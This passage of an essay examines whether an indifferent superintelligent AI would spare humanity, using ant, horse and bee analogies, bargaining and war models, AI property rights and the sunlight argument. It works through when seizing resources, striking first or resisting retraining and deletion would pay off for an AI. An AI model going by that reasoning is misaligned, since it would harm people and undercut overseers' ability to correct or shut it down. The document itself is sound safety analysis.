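A single case is much weaker evidence of how likely the outcome is. Musk made this point to the journalist Kara Swisher in a later podcast interview, which Picciano quotes in *Elon Musk Podcast*: "It's a risk not a prediction." Swisher recalled that Musk had once told her AI would treat people like house cats, and had only later switched to anthills. People are far more intelligent than both cats and ants, yet they feed cats and pay their vet bills, so the gap in intelligence can't explain why the two animals fare so differently. Much of the difference comes from how much people care about them. Anyone who compares people to ants rather than cats is therefore assuming that the AI will give people little or no weight, and the comparison illustrates that assumption without giving evidence for it.

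Harris draws a stronger conclusion than his example supports. He says that with machines so much more competent than we are, "the slightest divergence" between their goals and ours could destroy us. But our goals diverge from those of ants about as far as goals can, and we leave most ants unharmed.

### How ants have fared under real builders

In *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth*, Schultheiss, Nooten and colleagues (2022) used data from every continent to produce what they call a conservative estimate of 20 quadrillion living ants, or roughly 2.5 million for each person. Together, ants weigh more than all wild birds and mammals, according to the researchers' article for general readers, *Earth harbours 20,000,000,000,000,000 ants* (2022).

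Roads occupy little of the land that ants live on. In a 1998 review of road ecology, Richard Forman and Lauren Alexander estimated that roads and their verges cover about 1% of the United States. Even if they covered the same share of land worldwide, and ants had once been spread evenly across all land, road-building would have taken the homes of about 200 trillion ants and left the other 99% of the land alone.

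The side effects of a road reach much further than the tarmac. Forman and Alexander estimated that roads affect the ecology of 15 to 20% of the United States, or 15 to 20 times the area they cover. Traffic noise drives animals away, runoff carries sediment into streams, and a busy road can split one population into two that no longer mix. Forman and Alexander judged these effects more important than roadkill, which does not limit the numbers of most species. Much of this research concerns animals larger than ants, so the estimate doesn't apply directly to ants, but it does show that measuring only the land a builder takes can badly understate the harm.

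The ant researchers also warn that insect numbers are falling worldwide because of habitat destruction and fragmentation, chemicals, invasive species and climate change, although data on insects remain scarce. Apart from insecticide spraying, hardly any of this harm is deliberate.

Roads kill vast numbers of ants, although road-builders are not trying to kill them and do not come close to wiping them out. The comparison supports the claim that indifference does harm, but not the claims that an indifferent agent would deliberately oppose its victims or kill them all.

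### The Delhi Sands fly

Builders don't always ignore the insects in their way. The Delhi Sands flower-loving fly is about an inch long and lives only on patches of sandy soil in San Bernardino and Riverside counties in southern California. In September 1993, the US Fish and Wildlife Service listed the fly as endangered, just as San Bernardino County was about to start building a hospital on some of its habitat.

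The county moved the hospital about 250 feet and set aside several acres for the fly. It later wanted to rebuild a nearby junction to let ambulances through, and the Service warned that this would probably break the law too. The county, two cities and several builders' associations then sued, arguing that Congress had no power to protect a fly found in only one state. In *National Association of Home Builders v. Babbitt* (1997), a federal appeals court ruled against them two to one.

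The county yielded because the Endangered Species Act made it illegal to harm the fly, and a stronger government was ready to enforce the law. The county plainly felt no affection for the fly, since it went to court to be free of the restriction, and the fly had nothing to offer and no way to resist. The act exists because enough people cared about endangered species in general, though most of them had never heard of this fly. Other people's care therefore protected the fly through the law, and the builder's own attitude hardly mattered.

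Premise 5 of the argument failed here because destroying the habitat was no longer the county's best plan. The county was still vastly more capable than the fly and may have cared about it no more than before. People could be saved in a similar way only if someone cared about them and could constrain the AI system. The federal government could constrain the county because it was much more powerful, but no government would have that advantage over an AI system that had become more powerful than all of them.

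The rescue also came only after the fly had lost more than 97% of its habitat, according to the court. The act protects species in danger of extinction, so it does not protect an ordinary anthill on the same building site.

People sometimes spare animals, or try to, without a court order. Forman and Alexander describe tunnels and overpasses that the Dutch have built so wildlife can cross their roads. But people who care a little about animals can still kill them for convenience. In *Killing the ants*, Carlsmith recalls a shared house where ants were getting out of hand and the residents were reluctant to kill them. They discussed how bad a slow poison would be for the ants and whether crushing them would be more humane. In the end, they poisoned the colony with some disagreements unresolved.

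### Where the comparison exaggerates the danger

Ants have survived human builders partly because builders have many goals and want to build only a limited amount. A highway department wants a road between two towns, within its budget, by next summer, and it stops building when the road is finished. It also answers to people who want parks, farmland and quiet streets, all of which leave room for ants.

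Unlike real road-builders, the agents in the formal models can always use more resources. Suppose a builder's only goal was to pave as much land as possible. If it started with 1% of the land paved and expanded the paved area by 3% a year, it would pave everything in about 156 years. The survival of ants is therefore reassuring only about AI systems whose goals, like a highway department's, require limited resources. Watching people build roads can't tell us whether future systems will have such goals.

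Being small has helped ants too. A colony can live in a crack in the pavement. Wells's artilleryman says, "If we were the size of ants we might pull through." But he thinks the Martians will smash ships, machines and cities first, because these are too bulky to hide. People need farms, power stations and clean water on a large scale, and losing a modest share of these could harm them far more than roads have harmed ants.

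A more important difference is that people are making the AI systems, whereas ants had no part in making the builders. Developers can choose the training data, test the results, and decline to deploy a system that looks dangerous. How much this advantage helps depends on how well they can control what a system ends up pursuing. Yudkowsky and Soares think developers can't do this with current methods.

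Ants can't tell road-builders where their nests are, object to a route, or offer anything in return for a detour. People can explain what they want in detail, and an AI system trained on human writing already has most of that explanation. Communication prevents some harms that come from ignorance and makes bargaining possible, though it doesn't make the listener care.

### Where it makes the danger look smaller

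Ants pose no threat to a road project because they can't revoke the permit, switch off the bulldozers or start a rival construction company. Once the road is built, the builder has no reason to think about the surviving colonies again. The artilleryman in H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* hopes the Martians will treat people the same way. He plans for people to live in the drains, steal nothing and keep out of the way, because he thinks the Martians won't hunt them down if they seem to be "just harmless vermin".

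An AI system would probably see people as a threat if they could switch it off or build another to replace it. The inspector in the data centre example was a target because of what she could do, and so were the people in Soares's argument about rivals. The ants in the road story have no such power over the road-builders, so the story fails the test that Kovarik and colleagues set for models, that a model must include whatever the disagreement depends on. The story can illustrate how people might suffer as a side effect, but it can't be used to judge whether a system would deliberately act against them. Carlsmith's kitchen example comes a little closer, since those ants were themselves a nuisance and the residents set out to kill the whole colony.

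Builders also depend on ants more than they may realise. The ant researchers point out that many ants are predators that keep other insects in check, and think that monitoring ant populations is in humanity's interest. An AI system would have a similar reason to keep people alive while it relied on human technicians.

### If ants could decide what people want

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer reverses the comparison. He supposes that ants had somehow managed to align humans with their interests, and asks what success would look like. He counts humans as aligned if they do what the ants would want, according to the ants' own concepts, so indifference is no longer the problem. He tells seven versions, each as a short memoir by a human who serves the ants.

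In the first, people build bridges for their colony and spear anteaters, but never develop any science. Ants begin to die in large numbers from an unknown disease, and the humans simply carry on with their tasks. Three other versions let people learn about the world but limit how they can use what they learn:

- People study in their spare time and identify the disease as a fungus, but the things they do for the ants stay much the same as before.
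- People may only give the ants information. They manage to tell them where food and predators are, but they cannot explain infection to an ant.
- People may act on their knowledge, but only in ways that ants would recognise. They can steer an infected ant away from its colony, but an antifungal is off limits.

In all four of these stories, ants die whom better-informed or less restricted humans could have saved.

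Giving the humans more freedom leads to stranger results. In one version, they really want the satisfaction of killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them beside the colonies to spear them. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants before the humans kill it. In another version, the Ant Hill is a sacred concept that nobody may alter, but everything else can change. The ants remain on Earth and never learn what a planet is, while humans spread across the galaxy to protect them.

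The last memoir describes a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences, which tries to work out what ants would want if they could understand what humans understand. After some controversy, it decides that the ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, because ants that could understand such an offer would have to be very different creatures.

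In Conitzer's stories, the humans care about the ants in one sense or another, but this isn't enough to keep the ants safe, because the ants can't specify what the humans should care about. The road story leaves out this problem, since it suggests that ants would be safe if the builder cared about them. The designers of the recommendation system in the earlier example could have added community well-being to its objective if they had thought of it and found a way to measure it, but no ant could have ruled out anteater farms. Conitzer points out that stories about paperclips differ from the ants' situation because readers can see in hindsight exactly what went wrong. People facing a real superintelligence might never find out what went wrong.

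He acknowledges the analogy's weak points. Ants could never have brought any of this about, and humans and ants both evolved, whereas people make AI. He also suspects that many alignment researchers have a more modest AI in mind, such as one that can outpace people in speed or engineering without understanding the world better in every respect. That kind of system could still kill everyone, and he thinks methods designed for it are worth having even if they would fail for a true superintelligence.

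Much of the argument depends on whether some important things are permanently beyond human understanding, as infection is for ants. Conitzer thinks there is some evidence that they are, and mentions that physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics after a century. But people still used quantum mechanics to build lasers and computer chips, and they could tell whether the devices worked. A patient can also want a cure, and notice whether it works, without understanding the chemistry of the drug. Ants, as Conitzer describes them, have no concept of disease, so they could not ask for a cure. People would probably be better able than ants to say what they want from a system somewhat more capable than themselves, though it is harder to be confident of this if the system is as far beyond people as people are beyond ants.

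## Whether trade, bargaining or law would protect people

An indifferent system could still have selfish reasons to leave people alone. A shopkeeper who doesn't care about her customers doesn't rob them, because she earns more by selling to them and because the police would come if she tried. If similar reasons applied to a capable AI system, premise 5 would be false, and the system might do people little harm despite its indifference. Benson-Tilsen and Soares allow for this in their regional model, where an agent trades when trade is the most efficient way to get resources.

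### Why the better producer still trades

A machine that did every job better than people could still have a use for them because of *comparative advantage*, a principle economists have known since the early nineteenth century. Someone has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less than others do by spending time on it, and they can have one even if they are worse at everything.

Suppose that in an hour the machine can produce 100 units of computing or make 10 repairs to its own hardware, while a person can produce 1 unit or make 2 of those repairs. The machine is better at both, but it gives up 10 units of computing for each repair it makes, and the person gives up only half a unit. If they trade at 4 units per repair, the person can make two repairs in an hour and receive 8 units, instead of the 1 they could have produced alone. The machine gives up 8 units for the two repairs,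 instead of the 20 it would have given up by making them itself.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein expect comparative advantage to keep people useful to AI systems for longer than many assume. They think AI labour may become so valuable that an AI system would lose more by doing small jobs itself than by paying people to do them.

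The theory guarantees a gain from trade but not a living wage. The machine would pay at most 20 units for an hour of the person's work, because it could make the two repairs itself for that amount. If the land and energy that support a person for an hour could instead produce 30 units of computing, the machine would gain more from the land and energy than from the worker.

### When taking pays better

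Comparative advantage compares trading with not trading. A system that gives people no weight would also compare trading with taking.

Suppose the people on a plot of land produce 3 units of something the machine wants, and the machine could get 100 units by using the plot itself. If seizing the plot costs $c$ units, the machine ends up with $100 - c$. Trade is its best plan only if

$$3 > 100 - c, \quad \text{that is, if } c > 97$$

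So people's safety here depends almost entirely on the cost of seizure and very little on their usefulness. Even if they doubled what they produced for trade, the cost of seizure would still have to exceed 94 to protect them.

The people could also sell the plot and move. A machine that would need 50 units to seize it would pay up to 50 for it, so a peaceful deal is still possible. But if seizing it took only 2 units, the machine would offer no more than 2, which might not be enough to buy another place to live.

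A growing gap in power makes this worse. Suppose the cost of seizing the plot starts at 500 units and falls by 10% a year as the machine becomes more capable. After 15 years it is 103, and trade is still the best plan. A year later it is 93, and the machine does better by taking the plot, even though its goal hasn't changed. Its 15 years of honest dealing would be weak evidence that it would deal honestly the next year, because they would show only that honesty had served its goal until then.

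### What happened to working horses

Horses pulled ploughs, carts and buses until motor vehicles and tractors became cheap. Over the following decades, the number of horses fell steeply in countries such as the United States and Britain, even though they could pull as well as before.

Suppose a horse does \$3 worth of hauling a day and costs \$2 a day to feed and stable, so its owner makes \$1 a day. If lorries bring the price of the same hauling down to \$1, the owner loses \$1 a day by keeping the horse. When lorries replaced horses, a horse may still have had a comparative advantage in some job, but no job earned enough to cover its keep. Owners bred fewer foals and sent many working animals to slaughter, and they didn't need to be hostile to horses to do so.

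The comparison has an obvious weakness, which is that horses never owned anything. If they had owned their pastures, and courts had upheld their claim, they could have lived on the grass or on the rent whatever hauling paid. They also couldn't retrain, whereas many of the people who drove horses found other work. So the case is decent evidence that being useful is poor protection for a worker who owns nothing and can only do a few jobs. It doesn't tell us how owners of land would have fared. (Many of the horses that remain owe their place to people who enjoy riding or racing them, and an indifferent system would have no such tastes.)

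### Talking ants and useful bees

People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with us often point out that we don't trade with ants. In *We Don't Trade With Ants*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2023) argues that they are wrong about why we don't. Ants could do plenty of work that people would pay for, such as cleaning the inside of pipes, chasing other insects off crops or carrying glue to a crack in a wall. People can't get most of this work by force, since killing the ants would gain them only dirt and crumbs.

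Grace roughly estimates what it would cost to hire ants. A million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, which would cost around \$3 in sugar, or perhaps \$5 for more than bare subsistence. A colony of meat ants that strips a 1.5 kg carcass in three weeks moves about 70 grams a day, probably more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. So a colony could sweep that floor for about \$5 a day, whereas human cleaners in the United States charge around \$35 an hour. According to Grace, no such trade happens because people can't tell ants what they want or make them an offer, and an ant may not be able to remember a promise for five minutes. AI systems can talk to us, so this obstacle wouldn't apply to them.

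On this account, even a very simple message would help. If people could tell the ants in a kitchen to leave in return for a plate of honey in the garden, both sides would be better off. That seems right for kitchen ants, which are a nuisance, but it doesn't help the ants under Musk's road. They aren't an obstacle, so an indifferent builder would save nothing by warning them. Communication therefore does much less to protect those whose losses are a side effect than those who can make a plan easier or harder.

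Grace also concedes that people will at some point be less useful to AI systems than talking ants could be to us. Ants can do things that people can't, such as crawling through a narrow pipe, whereas AI systems may eventually be able to do everything people can. But AI systems might become very powerful well before then, and people might keep some niche uses for some time.

One reply to Grace is that bees make a better comparison than ants, because people depend on bees for honey and pollination. A huge gap in intelligence therefore doesn't make the weaker side useless.

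But usefulness doesn't guarantee good treatment. Beekeepers take the honey and often replace it with cheap syrup. They truck hives between farms, subdue the bees with smoke, breed them for docility, replace queens that lay poorly and destroy diseased colonies. In Quinn's terms, this is opportunistic agency. A beekeeper who didn't care about bees would still protect the hive, but only as far as its condition affected the honey and pollination. If the bees could speak, they could ask for more, but the beekeeper would have a reason to agree only if the bees could also leave or stop working.

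### Why rivals have a reason to settle

Two sides can gain from peace through trade, but even if neither produces anything the other wants, both can gain by avoiding the losses of fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) argues that if both sides lose something by fighting, both would have been better off agreeing to the eventual outcome beforehand. A good explanation of a war therefore has to include why the two sides didn't find a settlement that both preferred, not just that each hoped to gain from fighting or that no world government existed to stop them. *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025) describes how scholars have come to understand war as a failure of bargaining.

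Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies a standard version of this model to AI. Suppose a machine and humanity dispute a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, the machine wins with probability $p$, the winner takes everything, and the fighting destroys a share $d$ of the pot. The machine can then expect $p(1-d)$ from war, and people can expect $(1-p)(1-d)$. If the machine gets a share $x$ in a settlement, both sides do at least as well as they would by fighting whenever

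$$p(1-d) \;\le\; x \;\le\; 1-(1-p)(1-d)$$

This range is exactly $d$ wide, so a more destructive war leaves the two sides more room for a deal. If fighting would destroy anything at all, some deal exists, however lopsided the odds.

The terms of the deal are another matter. The following cases, apart from the first, which uses an example of Goldstein's, are illustrative.

| Machine's chance of winning | Share that war destroys | Least people would accept | Most the machine would leave them |
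|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% | 19% |
| 99% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

As the machine's advantage grows, a settlement remains possible, but people's share shrinks to almost nothing. How bad that is depends on what is being divided. Two per cent of the solar system's energy would be an enormous amount, but with only 2% of the world's farmland, most people would starve. If people couldn't survive on their share, they would have nothing to lose by fighting, and the deal would be useless even though it is the best option in the model.

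Goldstein limits the model to AI systems with roughly human-level power because the losses from conflict shrink as the gap in power becomes extreme. He says it does not apply to humans who step on anthills, for example.

Within those limits, the model implies that indifference and a shared resource give two sides something to dispute, but that it takes a further cause to make them fight. A buyer and a seller have opposed interests over the price of a car, and neither may care about the other, but they rarely fight. An indifferent machine is easier to bargain with than a malicious one, because Fearon assumes that neither side enjoys fighting for its own sake. An indifferent machine fits that assumption, whereas a malicious one might accept the losses of a fight. One further cause of fighting is that the stronger side would lose nearly nothing by it, and Fearon's theory includes others.

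### Hidden strength and promises that expire

Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational rivals might fail to reach a deal. They may have private information about their own strength or resolve and a reason to exaggerate it, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep an agreement. He also considers disputes over things that can't be divided, such as a throne, but thinks states can usually settle them with side payments or by taking turns. Powell (2006) argues that these disputes are really problems of trust too.

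Hidden information can prevent a settlement. Suppose that war would destroy 20% of the disputed resources and that each side believes it has a 70% chance of winning. Each side then expects to get $0.7 \times 0.8 = 56\%$ of the original resources by fighting, and no settlement can give both sides that much.

Goldstein thinks people and AI systems are especially likely to disagree about who would win a conflict between them. Scores on multiple-choice benchmarks are weak evidence of who would win. The two sides have never fought, the weapons would be new, and nobody can easily inspect how an AI system plans. People might also never think of bargaining with AI systems because they are sure the systems will always be docile tools. Some of this ignorance would affect both sides equally, and two sides that are equally unsure can still agree on the odds. But they may reason from the evidence in very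 different ways, and a side whose strength is hard to measure can bluff more easily.

The problem of trust is harder to solve because it remains even if both sides know each other's strength exactly. Suppose people have a 70% chance of winning a war this year but only a 10% chance from next year on, and both sides care about the next ten years. War again destroys 20% of the pot. If people fight now, they can expect 0.56 of the pot each year, or 5.6 over ten years. If they keep the peace, the machine can demand at least $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$ of the pot each year once it is stronger, which leaves them at most 0.28. Even if the machine gave them everything this year, they would get only $1 + 9 \times 0.28 = 3.52$.

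Both sides would be better off than in a war if the machine took 40% every year and left people 60%. People would get 6, compared with the 5.6 they could expect from a war. The machine would get 4, compared with 2.4 from a war it would probably lose. But the machine would have no reason to keep a promise to take only 40% next year. So even without malice on either side, people have a reason to attack now, and a machine that expects them to attack has a reason to strike first.

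Goldstein considers AI development a bad case for bargaining because capabilities rise with more computing power and data, sometimes jump unexpectedly, and could rise much faster once AI systems help to improve themselves. Sudden jumps are probably the most dangerous, since the sides may be able to keep adjusting their bargain when power shifts gradually. Some possible bargains would themselves shift the balance of power. A machine that agrees to keep a working off switch, for example, becomes weaker and so less able to enforce whatever people promised in return.

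Goldstein also worries that a war would be hard to limit. Human enemies often hold back without a formal agreement because certain lines are obvious to both, such as a coastline or the difference between nuclear and ordinary weapons. The economist Thomas Schelling called these *focal points*. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. A side that fights without limits against a restrained enemy gets 0.3, and the enemy gets nothing. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if a side thinks the other is more than 50% likely to show restraint too. AI systems may have no civilians or cities for people to spare in return, and their data centres may be inside human cities, so it is unclear what restraint would look like.

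His proposed remedies include better measurement of AI capabilities, a cap on how fast they grow, and a physical territory for AI systems, perhaps in Antarctica, so that both sides would have a border to respect. Better measurement could reduce disagreement about the odds, but it wouldn't stop one side from becoming powerful enough to break its promises. A cap would address that problem more directly, provided that somebody can enforce it.

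### Contracts with a machine

Salib and Goldstein argue that present law makes the problem of trust worse. An AI system is its owner's property, and the company may delete or retrain it at will. If the system's goals overlap with the company's by only 40%, the company has every reason to replace it with one that overlaps by 80%. The courts and police would back the company, so the system has a reason to act against all of them. The company gets the benefit of the replacement, but everyone shares the risk that the system retaliates. (Fearon's theory deliberately leaves aside wars that leaders start because others will bear the costs, so this adds a cause of conflict to his.)

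They model the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual peace to mutual attack. Suppose each side gets 3 if neither attacks and 1 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. (The payoffs here and below are illustrative.) Attacking is better against a peaceful rival, because 4 is more than 3, and better against an attacker, because 1 is more than 0. So both attack, and each gets 1.

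Salib and Goldstein doubt that a legal right not to be shut down would work, because it makes the AI system better off only by making people worse off, and people couldn't credibly promise to honour it as AI systems became more capable. They propose instead giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, all of which corporations already have. A single contract to keep the peace would be worthless, because the victims of a breach might not survive to sue. But courts can enforce small exchanges, such as computing time in return for a new drug, and billions of those would make peace far more valuable than it is now.

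If trade raises the value of mutual peace from 3 to 6, each side does better by keeping the peace than by attacking a peaceful partner, which yields only 4. Attacking is still the better choice against a rival who is about to attack, so trade makes peace stable once both sides expect it, but it can't create that expectation alone. Salib and Goldstein also point out that the law can't deter a system that has nothing to lose. If the system had property and contracts, a court could take them away.

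Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the proposal works only in a middle range of power. People can switch off a weak system, and a very strong one might need nothing from people and face no risk in attacking them. In the game above, if a stronger machine could get 50 from a surprise attack, a trading relationship worth 6 wouldn't deter it. Salib and Goldstein expect the middle range to be wide and to last for some time.

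Trade could also shorten this period. Property and contracts would let AI systems accumulate money and computing power, and Goldstein's work on war suggests that people should fear a rival whose strength is growing. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that AI systems might use their rights to empower themselves, but conclude that the rights would reduce the danger on balance. Goldstein notes that a rising power has less reason to renegotiate when it has a productive trading relationship. But this reason is weakest when the rising power could take everything with little loss to itself, which is when people most need the protection.

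### Avoidance and mutual disregard

Rivals in nature and in business often coexist without contracts. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves walk among their young, and the wolves hunt rodents instead, possibly because the monkeys help the wolves find easier prey and the wolves keep other predators away. Swimmers avoid jellyfish rather than trying to exterminate them, and people ignore most plankton. Competing companies, and even criminal gangs, often look for new customers instead of destroying one another, because a cornered rival can do surprising damage.

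Some people conclude that a misaligned AI system would most likely cooperate with us, avoid us or ignore us. They agree that a more capable system could destroy us more easily, but argue that it could also avoid us or work with us more easily, so greater capability is no reason to think it more likely to destroy us.

That last step is weak when the gap in power is large. A more capable machine can replace whatever people used to do for it, which removes its reason to cooperate. If it avoids people, it gives up the 100 units it could get from their plot. As its technology improves, it may be able to get even more from the plot, and seizing the plot becomes easier. The machine could also harm people while ignoring them, as loggers harmed animals they paid little attention to when they cut down forests.

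The count of peaceful cases is also misleading. People live in peace with a vast number of species mainly because they want nothing those species have. A fairer sample would be species that lived on land people wanted for farms or cities, and many of those lost most of their habitat. Still, the examples are evidence against the idea that rivals with opposed interests must fight until one destroys the other. Avoidance is fairly likely as long as people can make conflict damaging to the other side.

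### Law that the strong need too

Law could protect people even when they are no longer strong or useful. The economist Robin Hanson wrote in 2009 that what matters most in the long run is "a mutually acceptable law to keep the peace among us", rather than agreement on the right values (quoted in Johnston 2023, *A Case for AI Safety via Law*).

Shared law could protect the weak because the strong rely on it against each other. Retired people in many countries own a great deal that younger people could take by force, but the same laws protect the younger people's savings. Suppose that a thousand AI systems own 99% of the world's wealth in equal shares, and people own the other 1%. If the AI systems confiscated people's share and divided it equally, each would become about 1% richer. But if the precedent raised each system's own chance of being the next victim by slightly over one percentage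 point, it would lose more on average than it gained, and so would have a reason to leave people's property alone even if it didn't care about them.

The argument depends on there being many AI systems that fear one another. It fails if one system dominates. Salib and Goldstein think it plausible that the first system with human-level abilities will be the only one that matters, since millions of copies with the same goals could act as one. The argument also fails if AI systems can take people's property without putting their own at risk. European settlers in many colonies upheld property law among themselves while taking land from the people who already lived there. They distinguished the two groups clearly enough that they didn't fear for their own farms. AI systems could probably distinguish themselves from people just as clearly.

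Johnston holds that a safe society requires AI systems and people to know the law, try to follow it, and face effective intervention when they break it. A capable system could easily learn the law, but an indifferent one would try to follow it only when doing so served its goal. Protection would therefore depend mostly on enforcement, which requires an enforcer stronger than the party it restrains, as the case of the Delhi Sands fly showed. If no human government were strong enough, the only effective enforcers would be other AI systems, and they would have a reason to uphold people's rights only while doing so helped secure their own.

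## Whether a small amount of care would be enough

Strict indifference means giving human values a weight of exactly zero, but a real system's weight might differ slightly from zero. An AI system that learned from human writing and human approval might care about people slightly, much as someone who never thinks about snails may still step around one on the path. If sparing people used almost none of a powerful system's resources, even slight care could make sparing them its best plan. Premise 5 would then fail even if trade and law did nothing to protect people.

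The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued this in a 2023 comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, the post in which Soares gives his arguments about fuel and rivals. A superintelligence would gain so little by killing people, Christiano wrote, that even a faint preference for or against their survival would outweigh that gain. So he thinks the important question is whether the AI would really give human survival no weight, which Soares's post hardly discusses.

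### The value of the Earth's sunlight

The Sun shines in all directions, and the Earth blocks a small disc of that light. If $R$ is the Earth's radius and $d$ is its distance from the Sun, the share it receives is

$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2} = \left(\frac{R}{2d}\right)^2 \approx \left(\frac{6.4 \times 10^6}{2 \times 1.5 \times 10^{11}}\right)^2 \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-10}$$

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. A system that had surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would give up that much by leaving a gap for the Earth. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), compares this to asking the French billionaire Bernard Arnault for \$77 out of a fortune of \$170 billion.

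People could survive on much less. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, or roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. (Growing their food in fields would take far more, because plants store only a small part of the light that falls on them.)

To see how much care this requires, suppose a system's score is the share of all resources it can use, plus a bonus $w$ if people survive. It leaves the Earth its light if

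$$w > 4.5 \times 10^{-10}$$

An AI system that gives human survival zero weight takes the sunlight that reaches Earth, but one that gives it a weight of one billionth leaves that light alone, even though it values everything else it could do with the Sun a billion times as much as human survival.

Christiano estimates that an AI system would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing everyone. Most of that gain would come from building its industry faster, because it wouldn't have to keep the Earth livable. He guesses that sparing people would delay it by closer to a month than a year. He also thinks pollution from rapid industrial growth is a much more plausible cause of death than the loss of sunlight.

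### When sparing people costs more

The sunlight figure applies to a system that already controls the solar system, but any system that people build will probably start on Earth. At first, the land, metal and power stations that people use would be a large part of what it could reach. Earth has about half the mass of the four rocky planets, so even after the system expanded into space, it would give up a lot by leaving Earth whole until it could mine the Sun or the outer planets.

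Whether that matters depends on how much the system minds delay. Suppose that sparing people halves the industry a system can start with, and that its industry doubles every year. It will then stay one year behind where it would have been. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), expects the delay to be less than a month, and very likely less than a year. He thinks AI systems would lose well under a billionth of what they could eventually reach. For a patient system, starting with half the industry might still be a tiny loss.

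An impatient system would lose much more from a month's delay, about 0.4% of its score if it valued each year 5% less than the year before. Greenblatt notes that impatience also makes a takeover less likely, since an impatient system gains less from the distant future and has more reason to accept a deal with people now.

Competition can make even a patient AI system hurry. Suppose two equally matched systems each double their industry every month and will divide the solar system in proportion to the size of their industry. If one waits a month to protect people, its industry ends up half the size of its rival's, and it gets a third of the solar system instead of half. Christiano thinks this kind of conflict is the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks one system could quickly gain a decisive lead.

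The table compares these cases. Every row but the first uses illustrative numbers.

| Situation | What the system loses by sparing people | Care needed, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| It is patient and secure, and leaves the Earth its sunlight | 0.000000045% | 1 |
| People have a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everything it has | 0.0001% | 2,200 times as much |
| It values each year 5% less than the last, and sparing people takes a month | 0.4% | 9 million times as much |
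| It is in an even race with a rival, and sparing people takes a month | 33% | 700 million times as much |

A powerful system could probably avoid the loss in the second row. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make people almost harmless using less than a trillionth of its resources. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, suggests that it could assign several superintelligent police to each person.

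A weaker system might have no such option. If killing millions of people raised its chance of seizing power from 80% to 90%, a weight of one billionth on human lives would not stop it. Slight care would therefore help people most once the system was secure, but they would first have to survive its struggle for power.

Damage to the Earth can also raise the cost of keeping people alive. In the discussion of *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, one reader imagines an AI system that would pay \$1 for a person's survival. That might be plenty while air and food are freely available. But if other AI systems were dismantling the planet, the person would need a habitat in space, which would cost more than \$1.

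### A small price is still a price

Yudkowsky wrote his post against a claim much like Tipler's, that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Arnault could send you \$77 without noticing, but his wealth is very little evidence of whether he wants to. Yudkowsky points out that even if Arnault handed out \$77 at random until his money ran out, he would make fewer than three billion gifts, and there are far more things than that to spend \$77 on.

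Some readers thought Arnault was a bad example. One said that he has given about \$100 million to charity, and that this share of his wealth is more than a million times the share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth. So anyone who guessed that such a rich man would spare something for the less fortunate would have been right. But he chose the causes, such as rebuilding Notre-Dame, and the gifts didn't help everyone who could have used the money.

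Another reader imagined GPT-100, a distant successor of today's language models, explaining that it won't preserve the Earth for humans because the older models GPT-99 and GPT-98 would then each want a planet too. The arithmetic supports this worry. If a billion others had as good a claim as humans to a planet's worth of sunlight, honouring all the claims would take 45% of the Sun's output.

People have some unusual claims on an AI system. They built it, they already exist, and they are asking to keep something rather than to be given it. These facts could persuade a system that cared at all about gratitude or existing creatures, but not a strictly indifferent one. Yudkowsky's reply therefore succeeds against the argument from the size of the solar system. It does not show that an AI system would lack even slight care for people, and he says he is refuting only that argument.

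### Reasons to expect slight care

One trillionth of humanity's resources is about \$100 a year. People spend far more than that on protecting wild places and many other goals that bring them little benefit. Christiano thinks they would also spend more than a millionth of their resources on helping whatever weaker creatures existed, provided the help didn't require big sacrifices. Since humans are the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed, he finds it strange to be confident that AI systems would be a million times less kind.

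He adds that many people are kind to powerless strangers, even though evolution was not directed at producing that kindness. AI developers do try to produce kindness, or at least the appearance of it. They train systems to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and they reward behaviour that users like.

A system with many unrelated preferences would have many chances to acquire a kind one. If it had a thousand preferences, and each had an independent 0.2% chance of favouring the survival of weaker creatures, there would be an 86% chance that at least one did. But the preferences would all come from the same training, so they might not be independent. If either all of them favoured it or none did, the chance would still be only 0.2%.

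Humans are a single example, which is weak evidence about minds that develop very differently. One difference Christiano takes seriously is that evolution shaped human motives before people were very intelligent, whereas developers keep training AI systems as they become more capable. He concedes that if kindness were a significant handicap in training, enough training would eventually remove it. Soares is much more pessimistic. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he says that getting an AI system to care even a tiny amount, and to keep caring as it becomes more capable and reflects on its values, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem.

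### Caring about the wrong thing

The bonus $w$ in the earlier calculation was for the survival of actual people. A system might instead value something that resembles people. Suppose it likes the sight and sound of happy humans, and a simulated figure satisfies this preference as well as a real person while using one watt instead of 100. The system could then run a hundred figures on the energy needed for one person. If it gave this preference more weight, it would only make more figures. Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI system would care slightly about something like humans, but he doesn't count replacing humans with an improved imitation as survival.

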